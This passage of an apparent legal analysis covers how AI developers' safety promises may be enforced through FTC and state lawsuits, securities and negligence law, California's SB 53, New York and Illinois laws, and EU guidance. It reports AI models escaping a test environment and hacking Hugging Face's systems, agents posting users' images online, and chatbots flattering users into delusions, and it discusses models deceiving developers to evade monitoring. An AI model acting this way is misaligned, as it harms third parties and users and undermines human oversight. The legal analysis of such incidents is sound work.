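The request for both marketing materials and incident records suggests an interest in deception, since investigators need both to compare what a company said with what it did. But Brinsa noted that in early October the FTC had not said whether it was pursuing deception, unfairness or both. The news reports in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) did not identify what conduct the FTC was examining, so nobody outside the agency can yet say that the case rests on a broken safety promise.

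Anthropic's testing incidents show how such a case might arise. The company told its Claude models, in the instructions for a set of security tests, that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines online. Brinsa points out that a false instruction to a model is not advertising, but telling corporate buyers in a sales presentation that agents run in contained environments might be. The FTC would need to find such a statement to customers and show that it was untrue.

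The FTC can challenge a practice as unfair even if the company made no false statement. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had posted to outside websites 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. Those users could hardly have prevented this, but the FTC might struggle to show substantial injury from 53 images unless the images were especially sensitive or the same weakness put many more users at risk.

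### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

The attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts on 14 October 2026 (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many competing products lack.

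These cases rest partly on safety statements. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while it harms children, and the states rely mainly on their consumer protection statutes (Carolino, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*, 2026). The attorneys general also mentioned OpenAI's admissions about agents that hacked companies, but their central complaint is about what a chatbot tells its users. They could win without showing that OpenAI broke any commitment to test for severe risks, so a victory might do little to establish whether such commitments are enforceable.

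Florida's earlier case comes closer to that question. On 1 June, the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under its deceptive practices statute and public nuisance law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) presents OpenAI's general safety statements as part of a marketing campaign, including a statement on its website that safety is "core to our mission". It also cites more specific messages assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, which would be easier to prove false.

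Florida also alleges that OpenAI spent only one week evaluating GPT-4o and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted longer, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The short evaluation, though not deceptive in itself, could become important evidence if OpenAI had told customers that its testing was thorough, because the company would then have to defend one week as a reasonable basis for that claim.

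Florida filed a motion in September to stop OpenAI building new models unless outsiders oversaw the work. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the motion was still pending in mid-November. By then OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would resume only with additional safeguards. The timing suggests that litigation may influence a developer before any ruling, though OpenAI was also under pressure over its hacking incidents.

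### The Public Citizen lawsuit

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They rely on the unlawful and unfair practices provisions of California's Unfair Competition Law, not on its ban on deception (Hetzscholdt, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, 2026). The nonprofits want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously researching more capable AI.

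The nonprofits rely on the companies' warnings being true, whereas in a deception claim they would argue that the companies' safety statements were false. After describing the catastrophic risks that AI executives have acknowledged, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) states, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It treats the warnings as admissions that the companies are knowingly endangering the public, so a company could lose this case even if it had kept all its safety promises.

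The nonprofits must first show that they can sue. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threats posed by the companies' models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss as grounds to sue in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), provided the organisation spent the resources to pursue an existing mission and not on the lawsuit itself.

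The nonprofits must then identify unlawful or unfair conduct. Of the five practices the complaint attacks, letting models hack other people's computers has the clearest connection to existing law. But computer crime statutes commonly require someone to have acted knowingly, which is hard to prove if an AI agent broke in without its developer's knowledge. The nonprofits also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights shared by the public.

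Environmental groups brought a similar combination of claims against Exxon Mobil over plastic waste. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed only part of that case. The case only partly supports the AI plaintiffs, because the environmental groups also alleged that Exxon had promoted its products misleadingly.

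The requested order may be the largest obstacle. A judge would have to decide how to measure whether a new model is more capable than an old one, and California courts can decline unfair competition claims that would require them to make complex economic policy. By the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. The Bot Mutiny report also mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Several companies face both that lawsuit and this one, which alleges that they will not slow down.

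### Investor claims

Investors can sue over safety statements that few consumers would read. Under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, an investor must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that the investor relied on it and lost money as a result. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume reliance, on the theory that the market price reflects public information.

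Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter for companies. It covers the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. If that document contains a material falsehood, the company can be liable to investors who bought the registered shares, even if it made an honest mistake. This is especially relevant to Anthropic, which filed its second amended registration statement on 10 November 2026. The same sentence could have very different legal consequences in that filing than on Anthropic's website.

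Whether investors can sue over a safety statement also depends on its wording. Courts dismiss many investor claims over vague assurances as puffery, but a false statement that the company tests every model could support a claim if the testing mattered to investors. Statements of belief are harder to judge. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. A developer that wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" in a filing might be liable if its own testers had just reported the opposite and the filing did not mention it.

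A 1995 statute protects many forward-looking statements, such as predictions and plans, if they come with meaningful warnings. It excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, but a company going public can still argue under case law that specific warnings made its promises less misleading.

In one such case, investors sued Massey Energy after an explosion at one of its coal mines killed 29 people in 2010 and its shares fell. The suit concerned the company's earlier statements about its safety record and its commitment to safety. A judge refused to dismiss the case, and the parties settled for $265 million. Massey had supported its general assurances with injury figures, which gave investors something specific to challenge.

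Warnings can also mislead if they present something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue such a claim against Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet had referred investors to general warnings about privacy failures without disclosing a flaw it had found in its Google+ social network. A developer would face a similar argument if it warned that its models "could" escape a test environment when it knew that one already had.

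Candid warnings reduce the risk of investor claims but can help other claimants. According to Platkin LLP, Anthropic warned in its filing that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. That warning would help Anthropic defend itself against an investor who later claimed it had hidden the risk, but the nonprofits quote it as evidence that the company should stop.

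Investor law also does little to require safety work directly. A developer can avoid the risk of a false testing claim by running the test or deleting the claim, and deleting it is cheaper. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that pure silence does not breach Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements. Any settlement would be paid to shareholders, so someone injured by an AI model would gain nothing from it.

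### Voluntary standards in negligence cases

Negligence law could help injured people who never saw the company's statements. A claimant must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their injury through that failure. Voluntary standards can help a court decide what reasonable care required.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also cites *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case in which tugboats without working radio receivers missed storm warnings and lost their cargo. Many tug operators did without radios, but the court still found the owner negligent because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

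The case supports part of the argument, because it means that a developer cannot defend itself just by showing that its competitors skip the same safety test. But it does not make every published standard compulsory. American courts generally let juries consider an industry standard as evidence of reasonable care, though a company may still persuade the jury that its own approach was good enough.

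The reasoning in the tugboat case is also harder to apply when nobody can measure the risk. Judge Learned Hand, who decided it, later expressed the comparison as a formula in which a company is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss and L is its size. Suppose a test costs $2 million and would reduce the chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point. The test saves an expected $10 million, so skipping it is negligent. If it reduces the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected saving is $1 million and skipping the test is reasonable. Experts on frontier AI could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how much a test reduces the risk.

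General standards do not remove that uncertainty. The NIST framework recommends that organisations identify, measure and manage risks, but it does not set a level of hacking ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, so a developer could follow it closely and still release the model. A claimant could more easily use the developer's own safety framework if it contained a specific test or threshold.

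Courts are wary of treating a company's own rules as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who slipped on a wet floor relied on the store's employee manual to argue that the store was negligent. The Indiana Supreme Court held that a company's rules can require more than ordinary care without making the extra care a legal duty. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to write weaker rules. The same concern applies to AI safety frameworks.

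A standard also helps only to show whether the developer took reasonable care. The claimant must still show that the developer owed a duty of care, which is often difficult when a criminal misused the product. California law starts from a broad duty to avoid causing foreseeable harm, while English courts are more reluctant to make one person responsible for another's deliberate wrongdoing. A public pledge can occasionally help establish a duty, because American law sometimes imposes one on those who undertake to protect others and do so carelessly. But the claimant generally has to show that the undertaking increased the danger or that someone relied on it.

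Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and they want AI developers to have similar responsibility. This is a reasonable proposal for new law, but it is weaker evidence of what courts would do now, because nuclear liability depends on special legislation.

Causation may be even harder to prove. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the developer can argue that the attackers would have succeeded with a competitor's model, or that the missing test would not have found the problem. The hospital would need records of what the model did and what testing could have revealed, and most of those records belong to the developer. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation would reduce liability for responsible companies. It would also give claimants better evidence against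 careless ones, so some company lawyers may not welcome it.

These objections are much weaker when a developer's own agents cause the damage. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. No outside criminal was involved, the victim was identifiable, and investigators could trace the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. If Hugging Face sued, the main issue would probably be whether OpenAI's containment was reasonable, and a published standard for isolating dangerous tests could affect the outcome.

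## Company safety frameworks that state law makes enforceable

Courts hesitate to treat a company's own safety rules as a legal duty, but a legislature can make them binding. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer decides most of what it promises, and the state can penalise it for breaking those promises.

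California was the first state to make companies' safety frameworks enforceable, after a more prescriptive bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, adopt safety protocols before training, and undergo annual independent audits. The next year's bill, SB 53, dropped all three requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Lawmakers instead built on companies' existing practices. In the findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

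### Who SB 53 covers and what it requires

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. It applies as soon as a developer begins training a model meant to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards that total. Only "large" frontier developers must have a framework, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

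The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover a chatbot that harms its users one at a time, as eight states accuse ChatGPT of doing.

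The developer must describe how it approaches ten topics. Four concern the decision to release a model: the thresholds at which its abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the review before release, and the use of outside assessors. Four concern the company itself: its security for unreleased model weights, its response to incidents, its internal governance, and the risks of using its own models internally. The other two are how the framework takes account of published standards and how the developer keeps it up to date. The Act sets no threshold and names no test, so a developer must explain how it defines dangerous hacking ability, for example, but is free to choose the limit.

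A large developer must also "implement" and "comply with" its framework, so the law regulates its conduct as well as its disclosures. If a developer promises in its framework to run a hacking test before every release and then skips one, the attorney general does not have to show that anyone read the promise, relied on it or suffered harm. The developer can avoid a breach by changing the framework first, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

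Other duties help outsiders notice a breach. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising the risk assessments done under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

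SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Unlike most consumer law, the ban is not limited to statements that could influence a purchase, so it could apply to a research paper or a letter to a legislator.

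The ban has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a safety manager announces that the company ran every promised test, relying on a log that later turns out to be wrong, the exception probably applies. It probably does not apply if the manager sincerely believed the tests had been run but never checked, because an honest belief can still be unreasonable.

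### Enforcement and the size of the penalty

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies only to large developers. A company below the revenue threshold must still report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

The $1 million cap is low for companies of this size. It equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. SB 1047 would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used in training, with a maximum of 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $200 million, the penalty could have been up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for the next.

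A developer could owe more in total than the cap suggests, because the Act does not define what counts as one violation. If a developer skips the same two tests on five models, the attorney general could argue for ten violations, while the developer might say it made one faulty decision. Even ten maximum penalties would cost little compared with delaying an important release.

SB 53 does not give the attorney general a specific power to halt a release, but it leaves other remedies in place. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against unlawful business practices. A customer who lost money because a developer ignored its framework might try to sue under the same law. The developer would reply that the legislature deliberately left enforcement to the attorney general, although the sentence in SB 53 it would rely on mentions only the civil penalty.

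Employees have clearer rights under SB 53, which prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for critical safety risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the authorities or to certain colleagues. These staff may be the only people who know that a test was never run. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

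### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had negotiated amendments with lawmakers and signed them on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports.

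The amendments replaced the original text with one that closely follows SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They addressed the governor's complaint about specificity by having developers supply most of the specifics themselves.

Illinois adopted the same template in July 2026. Its law is the first in any state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had also pushed for audits in California and New York, but neither state's final law included them.

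| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
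| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |

All three laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds and leave it to the state attorney general to seek civil penalties when a developer breaks its framework. The New York and Illinois laws state expressly that they create no private right to sue. Some other duties in the Illinois law, including whistleblower protection, begin a year before its framework duty, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

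The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement about its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the supervising office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe.

New York was still building its capacity to enforce the RAISE Act in late 2026. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, when Governor Hochul also suggested that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would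 expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposal for a stronger law, with audits by state-licensed auditors and possible limits on developers' computing resources.

Illinois's audit provisions are the largest departure from the template. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The White House Accord has no such publication requirement.

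### The allegation about OpenAI's risk tiers

The best-documented dispute about SB 53 so far began on 14 September 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. The Midas Project cannot itself sue for the penalty.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May. The framework committed OpenAI to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI was to place the model in one of three tiers, each with different safeguards. According to Forlini, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model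 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI did publish assessments under its separate Preparedness Framework, and put Astra in that framework's highest category for cyber risk. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the Governance Framework explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. If so, OpenAI's explanation is more convincing for cyber risk than for the risk of a model escaping human control.

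If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, the attorney general could argue that it failed to comply with its framework. If OpenAI assigned them internally but did not publish them, the attorney general could still argue that it breached the separate duty to summarise its assessment results when it released each model. Developers can redact details for reasons such as security or trade secrets, but they generally have to describe and justify what they removed, so leaving the results out without explanation would not meet that requirement.

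OpenAI would have a better defence on harmful manipulation, because SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks and does not list manipulation among the ways a model can create one. The four risks in OpenAI's document match those in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A California court might therefore have to decide whether a promise that a company wrote mainly for European regulators is part of the framework that California can enforce.

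If the attorney general counted one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Counting each missing tier separately would raise it to $12 million, or $9 million if manipulation were left out. OpenAI's claim that it complies could be another violation if false, though the good-faith exception would probably protect the company if it had interpreted its own framework reasonably.

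### The Hugging Face investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened a formal investigation into the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. At the end of September, his office announced that he had served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). The announcement does not report any finding that the company broke the law.

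The incident seems a natural case for SB 53, but it may not count as a "critical safety incident". The Act recognises four kinds, and there are difficulties with each:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk probably has to reach the scale in the definition, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI reported nothing of that size.
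- Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception of the developer counts without any injury, but the model must have used it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The attorney general has the most room to argue under the fourth kind. A model that hides its activity from OpenAI's monitors may be deceiving the company, but escaping through a software flaw is not obviously deception. The exclusion would depend on the test's purpose, so it might not apply if OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability and the models also deceived their testers.

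New York and Illinois use the same four definitions, so their shorter deadlines would make no difference to an incident outside those definitions. A simple fix would be to require developers to report any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer system, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers would then have to report some minor incidents, but regulators would also learn about containment failures before one caused a disaster.

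OpenAI could have broken SB 53 even if it had no duty to report the incident. Its framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that models circumvent oversight, so investigators can compare what it promised about containment with what its engineers did. They can also check whether its public account of the incident was misleading. The investigation may also cover other California laws, because the attorney general's announcement refers to incidents involving OpenAI's models and does not limit the inquiry to SB 53.

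### Whether the laws reward vague promises

A law that penalises broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less, because a specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. One developer might write that it will run a named hacking test on every model and will release models that score above 60% only with two specified safeguards. Another might write that it will assess cyber risks and apply proportionate safeguards. If neither runs the test, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that it assessed the risk in another way.

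The Midas Project's complaint, for example, could identify missing tiers because OpenAI had committed to four risks and three tiers. If OpenAI had promised only to consider serious risks before release, the watchdog would have had much less to complain about in the same publications.

The required contents only partly guard against vague frameworks. A developer that leaves out one of the ten topics has not published a compliant framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for that alone. But the California and Illinois laws require only a description of how the developer approaches each topic, which a company might satisfy with a few general sentences. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, which gives the state a stronger case against a framework that contains almost no detail. Much will depend on how regulators apply these words. *Trust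 but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the design choices California still faces.

Publishing the frameworks also puts some pressure on developers, because customers and researchers can compare them. A developer that replaces a numerical threshold with the word "proportionate" must publicly justify the change if it is material. The pressure is strongest when readers can choose another developer and care how the frameworks differ. A business that needs the most capable model may buy it even if its developer's framework is weak.

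Outside verification could help more, though California requires little of it. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how far they were involved with each model, but the Act does not expressly require it to use any. In Illinois, auditors will have to report whether a developer has substantially complied with the framework requirements. An auditor could therefore check whether the developer kept its promises, and also report a failure if the framework describes its thresholds in too little detail. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and "substantially complied" leaves room for a generous judgement. There will be no evidence on how this works until after the first audits in 2028.

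Ziosi defends the model differently, arguing that SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for later policy. On this view, companies know most about their own models and should design their own precautions, while the state checks their claims and learns which practices work. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares all three state laws, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing today's test scores into a statute, but a weaker defence of vague frameworks, because lawmakers can learn little from a framework without thresholds. Ziosi also accepts that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

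If a penalty capped at $1 million is too small to change a developer's behaviour, it also gives the developer little reason to weaken its framework. Bad publicity probably matters more. Raising the cap to, say, 5% of revenue would make specific promises much riskier for developers. Larger penalties would therefore need to come with minimum standards for what a framework contains, such as a measurable threshold for each major risk and a named method of testing it.

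### Federal and constitutional challenges

A federal law could override all three state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. A federal contract could therefore remove a California duty in a particular case.

By mid-2026, Congress had not settled whether federal law should pre-empt state AI laws. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) notes that two attempts at pre-emption had failed before the White House published its own proposals in March. In June, Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that federal legislation had stalled while states passed more laws.

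President Trump's executive order of December 2025 opposed state regulation, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order. The order directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House Accord cannot pre-empt state laws either, because it is a voluntary commitment. In October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described the court fight over Colorado's AI law, which does not follow the California template.

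OpenAI has endorsed the shared state template as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState. Sam Altman also called for federal regulation on the day the Midas Project's allegation became public. A federal law modelled on SB 53 would preserve most of what the states have done. If Congress only pre-empted the state laws, the frameworks would become voluntary again, binding only to the extent that contract, consumer and securities law makes them so.

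Opponents could also argue that the laws interfere with trade between states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not burden it excessively, even when Congress has not acted. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) raised this concern about proposals in California and New York in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule about training or testing affects customers everywhere.

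The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. The Court rejected the farmers' challenge and held that a state law is not invalid just because it has large effects elsewhere. The three frontier laws are also similar enough that a developer can meet most of their requirements with one framework, which helps the states defend them. Conflicting rules on how to train a model would be easier to challenge.

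The First Amendment may be a more serious threat to the duty to publish. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly compels it to give opinions about disputed risks. California would answer that companies are disclosing facts about the safety of their own products, which states have more freedom to require, and that each developer chooses its own thresholds and methods.

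Even if that challenge succeeded, the duty to follow a framework might survive, because it regulates what a company does and SB 53 lets a court strike down one provision and keep the rest. The attorney general could still penalise a developer for skipping a promised test. But outside groups like the Midas Project could no longer compare the promise with the release, and the state would have to rely on subpoenas and whistleblowers to detect a broken promise.

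## Regulator guidance: whom it binds and who can challenge it

California can hold a developer to the safety framework it published. Courts can similarly hold a regulator to its published guidance, so guidance often restricts the regulator that issued it more than it restricts companies. The EU, the UK and the US differ on how strict that restriction is, and on whether a company that finds guidance too strict, or a campaign group that finds it too weak, can challenge it in court.

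### How far EU guidance binds courts and the Commission

In *Grimaldi* (C-322/88, 1989), the Court of Justice held that an EU recommendation gives individuals no rights they can enforce. But national courts must take it into account, particularly when it helps them interpret national law or supplements binding EU rules. A judge can still reject the recommendation after considering it. The case arose because Belgium's occupational disease fund refused to compensate a worker for a hand condition that was not on the national list. The European Commission had recommended that member states compensate workers for a wider range of diseases, and a Brussels court asked whether this helped him.

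The Commission has less freedom to disregard its own guidance. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005), members of a cartel of district heating pipe makers objected that their fines were retroactive, because the Commission had calculated them using guidelines it published after the cartel ended. The Court held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes such guidelines, and cannot depart from them in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment.

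The pipe makers still lost because the Court said they should have foreseen that the Commission might change its fining policy, so they had no right to its earlier, more lenient approach. A company can therefore insist that the Commission apply its current guidelines consistently, but usually cannot stop it from changing them.

Commission guidance does not restrict other authorities in the same way. The Commission had announced that it would generally not pursue agreements between competitors with a small combined market share. The travel company Expedia relied on that announcement when the French competition authority fined it over an agreement with the French railways. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that the announcement limited only the Commission, and that a national authority could act against agreements below the market-share threshold.

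### The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models

The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on which models and companies are subject to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. It presents them in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a complement to the code, which it had published eight days earlier. The guidelines mainly help a company work out whether it is a provider, and the code covers how a provider can comply.

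The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", which nobody can measure directly, so the guidelines use computing power as a proxy. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

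Suppose a company takes a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and uses another 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> to make it better at finding software flaws. That is a fifth of the original computing power, below the guidelines' one-third threshold, so under the guidelines the company does not become a provider and has no duty to evaluate the modified model. If the Commission fined it anyway for not evaluating the model, the company could rely on *Dansk Rørindustri* and demand an explanation. The Commission might answer that the threshold was only indicative and that the extra training had made the model far more dangerous. That might justify treating the company as a provider from then on, but it would be a weaker justification for a fine, because the company had followed the Commission's published advice.

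The guidelines cannot change the Act, and the Commission accepts in them that only the Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. If the Court decided that a much smaller modification could make a company a provider, the one-third test would offer little protection in future cases. The Commission could also lower the threshold. A company planning its next model around the current threshold would probably have no legal complaint, provided the new one did not apply to what it had already done.

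### Getting EU guidance into court

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU courts annul acts with binding legal effects, but expressly excludes recommendations. Belgium challenged a Commission recommendation on protecting people who gamble online, arguing that the Commission had no power to act in this area. In *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P, 2018), the Court of Justice refused to consider that argument because nothing in the recommendation's wording, content or purpose made it binding. A text called a recommendation might still be open to challenge if the Commission wrote it as a set of obligations.

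The European Banking Authority issued guidelines on how banks should design and monitor retail products, and the French supervisor announced that it would comply with them. The French banking federation challenged that announcement in France's highest administrative court, which referred questions to the EU Court of Justice. In *FBF* (C-911/19, 2021), the Court of Justice confirmed that nobody could seek direct annulment of the guidelines, because they were not binding. However, it held that it could rule on their validity when a national court asked, and it upheld them.

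This route will be harder to use against the AI guidelines. The French bankers could challenge a national authority's decision, whereas the Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A suitable case might start as a commercial dispute. A software company that uses a modified model might, for example, sue the business that modified it, claiming a right to technical documentation under Article 53. It is unsettled whether private parties can enforce that article, but if the court accepted that they can, it might have to decide whether the defendant was a provider. It would then have to consider the one-third test and could ask the Court of Justice whether the test was compatible with the Act.

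A developer that the Commission has fined has the simpler option of asking the EU courts to annul the fine, which is a binding decision, and arguing in that case that the guidelines misinterpret the Act. Safety campaigners who think the one-third test lets dangerous modifications escape regulation have no equivalent option, because the Commission's failure to fine someone gives them no decision addressed to them. They would have to wait for a dispute between other people. Challenges to the EU code of practice raise separate questions, because the Commission formally assessed the code's adequacy.

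### UK courts and published policy

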